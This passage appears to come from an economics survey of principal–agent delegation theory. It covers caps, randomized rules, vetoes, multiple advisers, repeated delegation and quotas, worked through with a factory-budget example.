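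For example, suppose a project has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10 million euros, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 0.1 million euros to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. A principal who applied this reasoning to overshooting would permit almost nothing. At k = 10,000, the best fixed sum for the factory is about 100,000 euros, and it approaches zero as k grows.

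William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under the special assumptions that the probabilities fall slowly enough and that people value the harm as if it could grow without bound. If there is a worst possible loss, the expected loss is finite and ordinary comparisons work again. In the example, ending the list at 10 billion euros gives an expected loss of 0.4 million.

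The reply makes the expected loss finite, but the figure can still depend heavily on the largest loss considered. If each tenfold larger loss were only five times less likely, ending the list at 10 billion would give an expected loss of 1.5 million, and ending it at 10 trillion would give 12.7 million. The right amount of discretion would then depend on a guess about the worst case, which past data can do little to inform. Weitzman's argument also doesn't help choose between acting and refusing to act when both carry catastrophic risks, because if both expected losses are infinite, neither is larger.

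### When nobody knows the odds

A firm entering a new market may have no idea how likely strong demand is. *Delegation without Priors* looks for the rule that gives the principal the smallest expected loss in the worst state. In the standard example, the earlier result for caps holds for every fixed set of permitted actions, so none does better by this measure than the better of full delegation and a single fixed action. If the manager's choice varies with the state, then in some state the manager gets his or her favourite sum or one even further above what headquarters wants, and headquarters loses at least b². If the choice never varies, headquarters loses at least 1/4 in one of the extreme states. The smallest worst-case loss from any fixed set is therefore the smaller of b² and 1/4.

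At b = 0.2, the loss under the usual cap of 8 million never exceeds 0.04, which is also the loss from full delegation. Keeping the cap therefore doesn't raise headquarters' worst-case loss, and it lowers the average loss if the states turn out to be equally likely.

Headquarters can lower its worst-case loss by randomizing. If b = 0.5, full delegation and a fixed budget of 5 million both have a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose headquarters instead fixes the budget at 2.5 million with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the manager choose anything from 5 to 10 million. The 2.5 million budget does badly in strong markets, while letting the manager choose does badly in weak ones. Averaged over the draw, the loss is never above 0.1875 in any market.

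The best random rule lowers this to about 0.167. It always permits a default action,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

which is about 4.1 million euros here, and it always forbids sums between 4.1 and 5.9 million. Above this gap, the manager may get an interval whose floor and cap are random, or nothing beyond the default. The gap has a different purpose from those that help when the odds are known. Even with no demand at all, this manager wants 5 million, and would leave the default if any sum closer to 5 million were available.

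The random limits work because a sum that is always available is exactly what the manager wants in some state, and making it available only some of the time limits the damage in that state. The random variation also discourages exaggeration, as a fine would. The best rule equalises the expected loss across all weak and middling markets, meaning those in which the right budget is below 5 million.

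Headquarters can run the same rule in two stages. First it draws and announces the floor of the higher interval, and the manager either keeps the default or applies for more. Headquarters then uses a lottery to decide whether the application succeeds. The manager has to know the floor before applying, because a manager who didn't would compare the default with an average of all possible floors and sometimes choose differently.

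The benefit depends heavily on the bias. At b = 0.2 the best random rule lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.04 to 0.0393.

The best rule changes if the principal knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution, as *Random Cap* assumes. Suppose the manager's favourite sum is between 0 and 10 million and averages 5 million, and headquarters always wants 2 million less. The best rule is to draw a cap at random. The cap is 8 million half the time, 3 million about 4 per cent of the time, and in between the rest of the time. The worst-case loss is 0.037, compared with 0.04 for the best fixed cap. If headquarters knew the full distribution, a random cap could never beat the best fixed cap, because the average of several losses is at least as large as the smallest.

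### When the bias changes direction

*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) extends the worst-case approach to experts who want too much in some states and too little in others. It solves the problem separately on each side of the state where the two parties agree, and the side with the larger worst-case loss determines the overall guarantee.

In one example, the manager overreacts. In factory terms, the manager's favourite sum equals the right budget when that budget is 3.3 million, and changes by 2 million for every 1 million change in the right budget. The best rule gives the manager his or her favourite sum when the right budget is between about 2.3 and 5.4 million, and uses lotteries outside that range. Its worst-case loss is 0.041. A fixed cap of 7.8 million, with investment never below zero, has a worst-case loss of 0.049, so a simple limit gets most of the benefit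 with this kind of bias.

The result is stranger for an expert who reacts too little, such as the manager described earlier who dislikes both shrinking and expanding the plant. The formulas give a worst-case loss of 0.04 for this manager, compared with 0.0625 for allowing only 2.5 and 7.5 million and 0.111 for a free choice. But when the right budget is 5 million, which both sides want, the rule doesn't simply allow it, because the manager would choose it too often. The rule might instead give 3 or 7 million with equal probability.

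### When the principal does not know what the expert wants

If headquarters knows that the manager wants too much but not by how much, it can still set a single cap. With equally likely states, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, as long as this cap is above every possible bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 1 or 3 million, the best cap is about 7.8 million, slightly below the 8 million that is best for a known bias of 2 million. The larger possible bias gets more weight because losses grow with the square of the error.

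Headquarters could also let managers choose between sets of permitted options. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single cap is best if headquarters has a strong enough dislike of decisions far from the one it wants. Otherwise it should offer an ordinary range and a second set that reaches higher but has a gap in the middle. The less biased manager picks the set with the gap, since he or she will sometimes want its low options. The more biased manager rarely wants those and dislikes losing the middle ones, so he or she picks the ordinary range.

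*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) considers a principal who knows the odds but may know neither the size nor the direction of the agent's bias. If there is only one decision and no limit on the possible bias, the principal should allow no discretion. If several decisions share the same bias, Frankel shows that the principal gets the best guarantee by fixing the total and letting the agent divide it, as with the earlier joint budget for two plants. With ten factories, the expected loss per factory is 1/120 whatever the manager's bias, a tenth of the loss from fixing each factory's budget.

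If headquarters knows only that the manager agrees that stronger markets deserve more investment, it should ask for a ranking of the factories and assign preset sums in that order. With two factories, the sums are 3.3 and 6.7 million, and the expected loss per factory is 1/18, compared with 1/24 when the manager divides a fixed total. With ten factories, the expected loss per factory under the ranking is 1/66.

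These joint rules require the principal to know something about how the states vary. McGovern and colleagues find that if the principal knows nothing about the odds, including whether the states move together, linking similar decisions doesn't improve the guarantee. In the worst case, every factory faces the same demand, so the manager's division of a fixed total reveals nothing.

### Could a public body use a random rule?

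According to *Random Cap*, literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but an organisation could commit publicly to a lottery over approval ceilings. Public bodies do use chance to select jurors and to choose which tax returns to audit. Using chance to decide what an official may do is harder to defend, because two offices with identical cases could get different powers purely by luck.

The guarantee is also an average over draws, while the public gets only one. In the simple rule for b = 0.5, the manager must use a budget of 2.5 million a third of the time. If the right budget is 10 million, the loss is 0.56, more than twice the worst loss under a fixed budget of 5 million. Both sides would then want to draw again, and the rule would stop working if they expected to be able to. For a modest bias, the tiny improvement in the guarantee hardly justifies these problems, so an ordinary cap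 is better.

A more practical option for a body with many similar offices is to assign them different caps at random, so that the average loss across offices is close to the loss guaranteed in theory. Banks have randomly varied customers' credit limits in large field experiments. The random caps would also produce evidence about the odds, and once the body knew the odds well, it could switch to the best single cap.

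## Does a veto or a second expert improve the decision?

Many organisations choose something between full delegation and plain advice. Some let the expert propose an action and keep the right to refuse it, and others ask a second expert. A veto works well only if the fallback after a refusal is carefully chosen. A second expert helps most when the two experts want different things.

### A veto as a limit on discretion

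Under a veto, the factory manager proposes a budget, and headquarters either accepts it or imposes a default that it announced in advance. Headquarters decides after seeing the proposal and drawing its own conclusions from it, without having promised to accept any proposal.

Suppose the manager wants to invest 2 million euros more than headquarters does (b = 0.2) and the default is 8 million, the same as the best cap. A manager who wants 7 million proposes 7 million. Headquarters infers that 5 million would be right, but it can choose only between 7 and 8 million, so it accepts. It accepts every other proposal below 8 million for the same reason. If it takes any larger proposal as a sign that about 8 million is right, it rejects that proposal and invests 8 million. The result in every state matches the result under the best cap, although headquarters has committed only to the default.

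Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, proves that a principal can generally get the outcome of the best delegation set by keeping a veto and choosing the right default. If the expert's bias always points in the same direction, the right default reproduces any delegation set. It may not if the expert reacts too little, wanting too much in weak markets and too little in strong ones. Even then, a veto may be enough. For the manager whom headquarters should offer only 2.5 or 7.5 million, a default of 2.5 million has the same effect as that menu.

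The default has to be extreme. If it were 5 million, headquarters would reject a proposal of 7 million, because it could infer from the proposal that 5 million is exactly right. The manager would expect this and exaggerate. The best default becomes more extreme as the two sides' aims get closer, and at b = 0.1 it is 9 million. Headquarters must also have no other options after a veto. If it could impose either 5 or 8 million, it would use the 5 million to cut proposals it ought to accept. Mylovanov concludes that the principal must give up almost all control over the decision and keep only the choice of default.

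The US Congress set a default of this kind in its 2006 homeland security budget. It granted 340 million dollars for a system to track foreign visitors, but withheld 160 million until its committees had approved a spending plan. A veto is also easier to write into a rule than a delegation set, because the principal has to specify only one action.

### Why a veto often does harm

Rejecting a proposal usually leaves things as they were. Suppose the default is to invest nothing, again with b = 0.2. When the right budget is 1 million, the manager wants 3 million, and headquarters would rather invest nothing than 3 million. The manager therefore has a reason to make the market look stronger by asking for more. Headquarters knows this, so it distrusts modest requests even when they are justified.

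In one equilibrium, the manager gets nothing when the right budget is below 2 million. When it is between 2 and 6 million, the manager asks for 8 million. Headquarters estimates that 4 million is right, which is equally far from 0 and 8 million, and it accepts. Only when the right budget is above 6 million does the manager ask for his or her true favourite. The principal's expected losses are:

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
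|---|---|---|
| Veto with a default of zero | 0.016 | 0.088 |
| Plain advice | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Veto with the best default | 0.009 | 0.029 |

At b = 0.2, the veto with a default of zero is worse than ignoring the manager and investing 5 million, which gives a loss of 0.083.

This is why Dessein finds, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Mylovanov restates the result for equally likely states: full delegation is better than a veto with default d whenever b is at most (1 − d)/3. With a default of zero, this threshold is 3.3 million. Above the threshold, the veto can be better, provided the principal is not too averse to large misses. With a default of 8 million, the threshold is only about 0.7 million. Dessein's result therefore doesn't conflict with Mylovanov's,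 because Dessein takes the default as given, while Mylovanov lets the principal choose it.

The comparison also depends on how headquarters interprets unexpected requests, because a veto usually has several equilibria. If headquarters took every unexpected request as proof of zero demand, the loss at b = 0.2 with a default of zero could fall to 0.035, slightly below the loss under full delegation. But headquarters would have little reason to infer zero demand from a request for 4 million.

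*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) presents a model in which a veto is better than delegation at every level of conflict if the threat of a veto stops the agent from proposing poor projects that he or she would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough. In the factory example, the veto similarly prevents an investment that headquarters does not want when the right budget is below 2 million. If such weak markets had a probability above about 71 per cent, with the odds otherwise even, the veto with a default of zero would beat full delegation.

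A veto can also help when the agent wants the same thing in every state. Letting such an agent choose from a range of actions reveals nothing about the state. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* finds that a veto mechanism is optimal in this case if the principal is more risk-averse than the agent over options other than the status quo.

### When the informed party holds the veto

In some American states, school districts must put their spending plans to the voters. The voters then have both the veto and the private information, because only they know what they would accept. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal analysed the simpler case in which the proposer knows this too. In that case, the worse rejection would be for the voters, the more spending the proposer can get approved. Suppose a school board wants to spend 10 million dollars, the voters want 4 million, and rejection would leave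 the schools with nothing. The voters will accept anything up to 8 million, which is as far from 4 million as zero is, so the board proposes 8 million. If rejection left the schools with 3 million, the board could get at most 5 million.

In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) study a proposer who does not know what the veto holder wants and can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. Suppose the voters' favourite sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million. If the board proposes 10 million, it passes half the time, so spending averages 5 million. If the board lets the voters choose any sum up to 10 million, they choose their favourite, and spending again averages 5 million.

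A board that cares only about average spending is indifferent between these offers. A board with squared losses prefers the full menu, which avoids the risk of getting nothing. Its expected loss is 0.33 with the full menu, 0.50 if it proposes only 10 million, and 0.41 with the best single proposal, 6.7 million. Kartik and colleagues find that the full menu is best whenever lower favourites are more likely than higher ones, however the board feels about risk. Voters then often get exactly what they want, even though only the board can make proposals.

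If the voters' favourite is more likely to be high than low and the board cares only about the average outcome, the board should propose only its own ideal. More generally, it should offer less choice when the voters are more likely to agree with it, because it then has less reason to fear a veto. This reverses the ally principle because the board gives the voters freedom only to avoid a veto, whereas headquarters gives the factory manager freedom in order to use the manager's knowledge.

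Kartik and colleagues apply their results to salespeople who show customers several products and to prosecutors who choose the charges. A prosecutor who wants a murder conviction may include a manslaughter charge for fear that the jury would otherwise acquit. In Vidmar's experiment, many simulated jurors did acquit without that option.

### Closed and open rules in legislatures

A full legislature may consider a specialist committee's bill under an open rule or a closed rule. Under an open rule, members can amend the bill however they like, so the committee's bill is only advice. Under a closed rule, they can only accept the bill or veto it, and a veto keeps the existing law.

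The economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel compared the two rules in 1987 and gave a reason a majority might give up its right to amend. A committee that expects amendments has to be vague about what it knows. Under a closed rule, it can propose roughly what it wants, and the majority can infer the facts from the proposal. If the committee's bias is small, this added information is worth more to the majority than the power to correct the bill.

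In the standard example with a default of zero, the closed rule gives members a lower loss than the open rule when the committee's bias b is below about 0.15. Above that level, the committee uses the unattractive status quo to push through bills that go too far, and members do better by keeping the right to amend.

In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended their analysis to two informed members with differing aims. The legislature can compare what the two members say, but in the equilibrium Gilligan and Krehbiel found, it still doesn't learn everything they know. Later economists asked whether the legislature could learn all of it.

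### Two experts on one question

Suppose headquarters consults the finance director as well as the manager, and both want to invest too much. If they report at the same time, headquarters can act on the lower figure. Neither gains by exaggerating alone, because headquarters then sets the budget using the other's honest figure.

Battaglini (1999), an early draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that this arrangement is fragile. The two experts can agree to exaggerate, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. The arrangement also fails if each expert occasionally misjudges the market. Each then knows that their own figure matters mainly when the other's is too high by mistake, and in that case they benefit from exaggerating a little.

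Letting the experts speak in turn doesn't help either. The manager can exaggerate slightly, and the director has no reason to object because he also wants more. Krishna and Morgan show in *A model of expertise* (2001) that a decision-maker who hears two experts in turn cannot always learn the exact state, and that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction.

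If the two experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A director who wants a smaller plant has good reason to contradict a manager who exaggerates. Krishna and Morgan also find that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may reveal the state completely. The second expert therefore helps because the two disagree, and like-minded advisers can't replace that disagreement, however well informed they are.

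Opposed experts who report at the same time can also reveal everything, but only if headquarters threatens to respond strangely when they disagree. Suppose the manager wants 2 million too much and the director 2 million too little. If the manager says 6 million and the director says 5 million, headquarters invests nothing, so whichever one lied would have done better by telling the truth. Battaglini shows that threats like this can work if the two biases add up to at most half the range of possible budgets. But headquarters has no good reason to think zero is right after hearing 5 million and 6 million. The threat is consistent with equilibrium only because the experts are never supposed to disagree in this way, and occasional honest mistakes would make them do so.

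Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, show that headquarters can come close to full information without these threats if the range of states is large compared with the biases. A small version of their method divides the possible budgets into nine equal bands, from the lowest to the highest, and gives each expert three code words:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
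|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Director | X | Y | Z | Y | Z | X | Z | X | Y |

One expert's word leaves three scattered bands possible, but the two experts' words together identify a single band. If one expert is honest and the other gives a wrong word, the budget moves by at least two bands, or 2.2 million euros. An expert whose bias is only half a million euros doesn't gain from a shift that large. The principal's loss with advice from both experts is about 0.001, compared with 0.0025 from fully delegating to either one. With a single expert, delegation beat advice at this level of bias, so adding a second expert can reverse that ranking.

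Every pair of words has a meaning, so the method tolerates occasional mistakes. It fails if both experts' readings are always slightly off, because an expert near the edge of a band can't tell which word the other will use. Ambrus and Lu have other methods for this case, including one that uses an impartial mediator. They present the code as something a policymaker could set up, and do not suggest that real advisers divide their information this way.

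### Two experts on several questions

Experts who disagree with the principal about one matter may agree about another. Suppose headquarters must set budgets for a northern and a southern plant, and both managers know what each plant needs. Each manager wants too much for their own plant but has no bias about the other. Headquarters can ask the northern manager about the south and the southern manager about the north. Neither gains by lying, since each answer affects only a budget on which that manager agrees with headquarters.

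Battaglini (2002) proves that two experts can reveal everything in far more general cases, however large their biases. With squared losses, the two biases only need to lie along different lines. For example, an area manager might want an extra 1 million for both plants, while the northern manager wants an extra 1 million for the north only. Headquarters asks the area manager how much the north needs and the northern manager how much the two plants need in total. It then gives the south the difference.

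If the right budgets are 4 million for the north and 3 million for the south, the area manager's honest answer is 4 million for the north and the northern manager's is 7 million in total, which gives each region the right budget. If the area manager claimed 5 million for the north, the extra 1 million would come from the south, which the area manager values just as much. If the northern manager claimed a total of 8 million, only the southern budget would rise, since the area manager's answer fixes the northern one. The method works because each expert's answer controls only a choice about which that expert is unbiased.

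If budgets have no upper or lower limit, any pair of answers could be true, so headquarters needs no threats, and occasional mistakes do little damage. Collusion is a greater concern because the two experts might both prefer a different outcome. With squared losses, they cannot find a joint lie that both would stick to, but Battaglini notes that this protection can fail with other loss functions. The principal must also know the direction of each expert's bias to ask the right questions.

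Ambrus and Takahashi raise a more serious objection in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants too much for education and the other too much for the military. Battaglini's method would ask the first about military spending and the second about education. But one of them can give an answer that, added to the other's, exceeds the whole budget. The experts' honesty then depends on what they expect the policymaker to do in that case. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the range of states is limited and the biases are large, the experts cannot always reveal everything unless their biases point in sufficiently similar directions. Whether the range has limits matters more than how many questions there are. Since most real budgets are limited, Battaglini's result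 is safest when the biases are modest.

A single expert's advice on different questions is harder to separate. Levy and Razin (2007) point out in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that an answer to one question often reveals something about others. If demand in the north and the south moves together, an expert who is unbiased about the south but biased about the north has a reason to overstate southern demand, because headquarters will then raise the northern budget too. In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin find that when the conflict of interest is large, one expert's advice has influence only under very special assumptions.

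Battaglini's result also suggests that a legislature under the closed rule is not necessarily powerless just because it never rejects a committee's bills. It may have given each committee authority over exactly those matters on which the committee has no reason to mislead it, in which case the bills already match what the legislature wants.

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed in the laboratory that a second sender lets the receiver learn more. Real lobbying looks less like the theory. Battaglini motivates the theory with the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups presented evidence about health and the car industry's side talked about jobs. Each side spoke about the matter on which it was biased, whereas the method would have headquarters, or Congress, trust each side about the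 other matter. The lobbies could still be useful because they supplied evidence that others could check, which cheap talk does not allow.

### Paid advocates

Evidence takes work to find, and a principal may get more of it by hiring experts to argue for opposite sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why with a model in which investigators' pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard they searched.

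Suppose headquarters will expand a plant if it sees only favourable evidence, shrink it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and otherwise leave it alone. A search for either kind of evidence costs 10,000 euros and succeeds half the time. A single investigator who earns a fee when the plant changes size has a 50 per cent chance of earning it after searching for one kind. Searching for the other kind as well doesn't raise that chance, because the new evidence may cancel out the old, so no fee is large enough to make the second search worthwhile. Paying the fee when the plant stays the same size would reward the investigator for finding nothing.

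Headquarters can avoid this problem by using two advocates. It pays one 40,000 euros if it expands the plant and the other 40,000 euros if it shrinks the plant. When both search, each has a 25 per cent chance of winning, so the expected fee just covers the cost of the search. An advocate who does not search never wins. The fees motivate both advocates to search by giving them opposing biases, which delegation theory usually treats as a problem.

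The arrangement depends on payments tied to the decision, which delegation theory excludes. It also works better for evidence than for opinions, because headquarters has no reason to believe an advocate's unsupported claims. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side gains by hiding it, so headquarters will decide without that evidence if the opponent doesn't find it too.

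## How should discretion change when the same expert decides again and again?

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates earn fees that depend on the decision. If the same expert will decide again, a principal who can't pay such fees can still reward restraint now with more freedom later. Repetition also gives the principal a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce.

### Promises the principal has reason to keep

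In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek study a headquarters that can overrule any manager. Headquarters deals with a series of managers, who each make one request. Later managers see what earlier ones asked for, what they got and which decision would have been right. If headquarters ever breaks its promise about how it will respond to requests, later managers stop trusting it and give it only plain advice.

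Suppose the manager wants 2 million euros too much (b = 0.2) and headquarters has promised to approve any request up to 8 million, the best one-shot cap. A manager asks for 6 million, which tells headquarters that 4 million is right. Cutting the request would save headquarters b², or 0.04, once. In every later decision it would then lose 0.061 instead of 0.029. Let δ be the weight that headquarters puts on the next decision relative to the current one. It keeps its promise if

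b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (loss with plain advice − loss with the promised rule).

This requires δ to be at least 0.31 at b = 0.1, 0.56 at b = 0.2, and 0.75 at b = 0.3, so promises to more biased managers require more patience.

A less patient headquarters can still credibly promise a short menu, because the manager's choice from it reveals less about the right budget than an exact figure would. At δ = 0.25, the best credible menu in this example contains only 2.1 and 7.1 million. The manager picks the larger sum when the right budget is above 2.6 million. From that choice, headquarters estimates that the right budget is 6.3 million, so it is tempted to cut only 0.8 million. If the manager could name an exact figure, headquarters would be tempted to cut 2 million.

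| Weight on the next decision (b = 0.2) | What headquarters can credibly permit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 or 5.5 million (plain advice) | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 or 7.1 million | 0.042 |
| 0.56 or more | Anything up to 8 million | 0.029 |

If headquarters could legally transfer the decision, it would lose 0.040 however patient it was. That loss is smaller than under the two-item menu but larger than under the cap. Alonso and Matouschek find that such a transfer can be best only when the principal has little power to commit. Patience makes no difference when weak markets are so much more likely than strong ones that headquarters does best to fix the budget itself.

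They also predict that investments will come in fewer distinct sizes in firms whose top managers change often, though they don't test this.

Sometimes the adviser stays while the decision makers change, as when British civil servants outlast the governments they advise. Alonso and Matouschek observe, without a full analysis, that a patient enough adviser in this position would report the exact truth and let each government do what it wants. A government might then do better with a career official who disagrees with it than with its own appointee, unless the appointee shares its aims exactly.

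### How freedom is earned and lost

When the same manager stays, headquarters can also reward or punish the manager for past decisions. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, study a manager who knows which projects are available. The manager's favourite is always available, but the company's favourite is only sometimes available. Headquarters sees only the project the manager proposes, so when that is the manager's favourite, it can't tell whether the company's favourite was unavailable or the manager passed it over.

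For example, suppose the company's favourite is worth 3 to the company and 2 to the manager, while the manager's favourite is worth 2 to the company and 3 to the manager. The company's favourite is available half the time. If the manager proposes it whenever possible, the company earns 2.5 on average. If the manager always chooses the manager's favourite, the company earns 2. If headquarters accepts only the company's favourite and otherwise does nothing, the company earns 1.5 on average.

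Headquarters starts by trusting the manager and tracks which projects he or she proposes. The manager's expected future benefit rises with each proposal of the company's favourite project and falls with each proposal of his or her own. The proofs by Li and colleagues give exact formulas for these changes. If both sides give the next decision a weight of 0.9 and the manager currently expects an average benefit of 2.5 per decision, the manager gains a chance of permanent freedom after proposing six company projects in a row, and faces a risk of permanent restriction after proposing seven of his or her own in a row.

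Headquarters delays both outcomes as long as it can, because each lowers the company's earnings. A manager close to permanent freedom has a lot to lose, so headquarters can motivate the manager at no expense by threatening to withdraw the promise. Once it grants the freedom, it has nothing left to offer. One of the two outcomes is still certain to happen eventually, because a long enough run of good or bad luck will occur. The company's average earnings then fall from 2.5 to either 2 or 1.5. Two identical companies can end up with different structures only because different projects happened to be available early on.

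This decline depends on headquarters being unable to see which projects are available and unable to pay a bonus for choosing the right one. An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), shows that if headquarters could do either, a sufficiently patient pair could cooperate indefinitely.

Past promises can also stop a company from acting on public information. In the draft, the owner of an old firm may delay or refuse a publicly known opportunity that she would adopt at once in a new firm, because adopting it would break a promise to an employee. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies this to the American retailer Sears, which kept its loss-making mail-order catalogue for years after analysts advised closing it. The catalogue's managers had gained power because it once brought in much of the company's revenue. The case illustrates the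 theory but doesn't test it, since ordinary reluctance to close a famous business would look the same.

A principal can get even an opponent to moderate its policies by offering to help it stay in power. Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024) model a principal who influences which of two rivals holds office. The principal first tries to keep the less friendly rival out, but makes this offer if that rival wins anyway.

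### Spending freedom like a budget

Permanent freedom is a credible reward in the example above because the manager's favourite project still earns the company something. Suppose instead that most projects lose money and the manager wants to adopt them all. Headquarters would not keep a promise to approve everything forever, because it would do better to stop investing.

In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study an informed agent who has lower standards than the principal. The principal uses a budget that changes over time to reward the agent's restraint by allowing some bad projects later. Because the principal can't promise such rewards indefinitely, the agent inevitably loses autonomy. They describe an organisation that, as it ages, earns less in total but gets a higher return on what it invests.

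The ability to commit doesn't always prevent this loss of freedom. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) consider a labour authority that regulates a firm biased against one group of applicants. Only the firm can judge each applicant's quality. Hiring an applicant from that group gives the firm more freedom, and rejecting one brings it closer to losing control. Under the best rule, the firm is certain to lose control eventually, and the authority then hires every applicant from the group, whatever their quality. In the basic model, the average applicant is worth zero to the authority, so by then the authority gains nothing from the firm's knowledge.

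A principal that can commit must also choose how to measure the freedom it owes. Bird and Frug (2016), in *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, find that the best reward is a period, starting immediately, during which the agent may pursue every rewarding opportunity that arises. Suppose a manager finds one pet project a month, each worth 10,000 euros to the manager, and a useful but unpleasant task costs the manager 30,000 euros. Headquarters should offer about three months of freedom to pursue pet projects, not three approvals. If pet projects arrived slowly, some of the approvals might still be unused when the next useful task came along, leaving headquarters with less to promise. After enough tasks, headquarters owes the manager unlimited freedom and can't motivate the manager to do further tasks.

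The principal rewards the agent early in Bird and Frug's model but late in Li and colleagues' model. The timing differs because Bird and Frug's agent can enjoy rewards and still take on useful tasks, whereas in Li and colleagues' model the reward is free choice, which replaces the useful project. Forand and Zápal (2017), in *The Demand and Supply of Favours in Dynamic Relationships*, also find that rewards come late when both sides see each opportunity but neither can fully commit, with the agent doing favours for the principal first and receiving them later.

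### When to stop an experiment

Sometimes the repeated decision is whether to continue a single project. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies an agent who knows more than the principal about the project's initial chances of success. The agent also values success more than the principal does, and so wants to keep trying for longer.

Suppose a good project produces one success a year on average, and a bad one produces none. Each success is worth 2 million euros to headquarters and 4 million to the manager. Each of them could instead get a safe 1 million a year, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Each year without success multiplies the odds that the project is good by about 0.37. Under the formula in Guo's talk on the paper, headquarters would stop when the probability that the project is good falls to 8.3 per cent, and the manager would stop at 2.9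 per cent. The manager therefore wants to continue 1.1 years longer than headquarters, whatever the initial odds, so this is a problem of constant bias with time as the action.

The solution is again a cap, in the form of a deadline. If headquarters sets it at 3.5 years, the project stops, in the absence of any success, after the following number of years:

| Manager's initial estimate that the project is good | Headquarters' ideal | Manager's ideal | With the deadline |
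|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

Pessimistic managers choose freely and continue too long, while the most optimistic ones stop too early. In this example one success proves that the project is good, so headquarters removes the deadline. In Guo's more general model bad projects sometimes succeed too, so each success only extends the deadline. Headquarters can apply the rule by tracking what a hypothetical manager who began at 50 per cent would now believe, and stopping the project when that belief falls to 2.9 per cent.

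Guo also shows that headquarters never wants to change this rule later. A manager who is still working at the deadline must have started out fairly optimistic, and headquarters takes this into account when it sets the date. This rule is therefore easier to keep than Szalay's ban on middle options, which both sides may want to lift.

### A fixed number of approvals

A principal can also link many separate decisions through a quota. Suppose an expert reviews ten products, each equally likely to be worth anything from a loss of 1 million euros to a gain of 1 million. The expert gets the same extra benefit from every approval and would like to approve them all, but prefers good products to bad ones. If headquarters requires exactly five approvals, the expert gets the same total extra benefit from any five products, and so picks the best five.

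Headquarters earns an average of 0.227 million per product, compared with 0.25 million if it could see every product's value itself. With n products and n/2 approvals, it earns n/(n + 1) of that 0.25 million, which is two-thirds with two products, 91 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. Martellini and Menzio report that Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that quotas become optimal as the parties become infinitely patient.

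A quota is less useful when the bias is small. Without a quota, an expert who gains an extra b million per approval approves everything worth more than −b million, which earns headquarters an average of (1 − b²)/4 million per product. With ten products, the quota does better only if b is above about 0.3. Below that, forcing the expert to reject a sixth good product, or approve a fifth when only four are good, does more harm than the quota prevents. A quota is also useless if all the values move together, as is a fixed total divided among several factories.

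Timing is another problem, because the expert usually sees products one at a time. Suppose there are two products and one approval, the extra benefit is 2 million, and the expert values next year's benefits at 80 per cent of this year's. Saving the approval is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 million to the expert, who therefore uses it on the first product if that product loses less than 0.4 million. *Budgets as Dynamic Gatekeepers* examines similar distortions in medicine, where doctors control access to care under a fixed budget for each period.

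One remedy is to let unused approvals grow over time. If an approval saved for a year counts as 1.25 approvals, the expert no longer gains by using it early. Martellini and Menzio credit Frankel (2016) and Malenko (2019) with showing that such discounted quotas are optimal for impatient parties if the expert's preferences don't depend on the state. When the expert also cares about quality, as in their hiring model, they find quotas too restrictive, because a rule that responds to the expert's record can make better use of the two sides' shared aims.

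### Letting experts choose their own limits

At the start of a relationship, headquarters may not know how good the manager's information will be. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013), the expert first chooses a delegation set, then receives information and chooses an action from that set.

Suppose a strong forecaster's signal is right 90 per cent of the time and a weak one's 40 per cent, and otherwise the signal is noise. The strong forecaster's estimates of the right budget range from 0.5 to 9.5 million euros, and the weak one's from 3 to 7 million. With a bias of 1 million, headquarters would cap the strong forecaster at 8.5 million and the weak one at 6 million. But if headquarters asked forecasters how accurate their signals were, the weak one would claim to be strong to get the higher cap.

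Kováč and Krähmer propose offering a choice between two sets, one with only extreme options and another with a moderate range. The weak forecaster expects to want something moderate and picks the second, while the strong one picks the first. With equally likely states, this beats a single set when the two forecasters differ greatly in ability relative to the bias. If they differ only a little, a single interval is best, because the loss from forbidding moderate options to the strong forecaster exceeds the gain from the better match.

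### When repetition stops working

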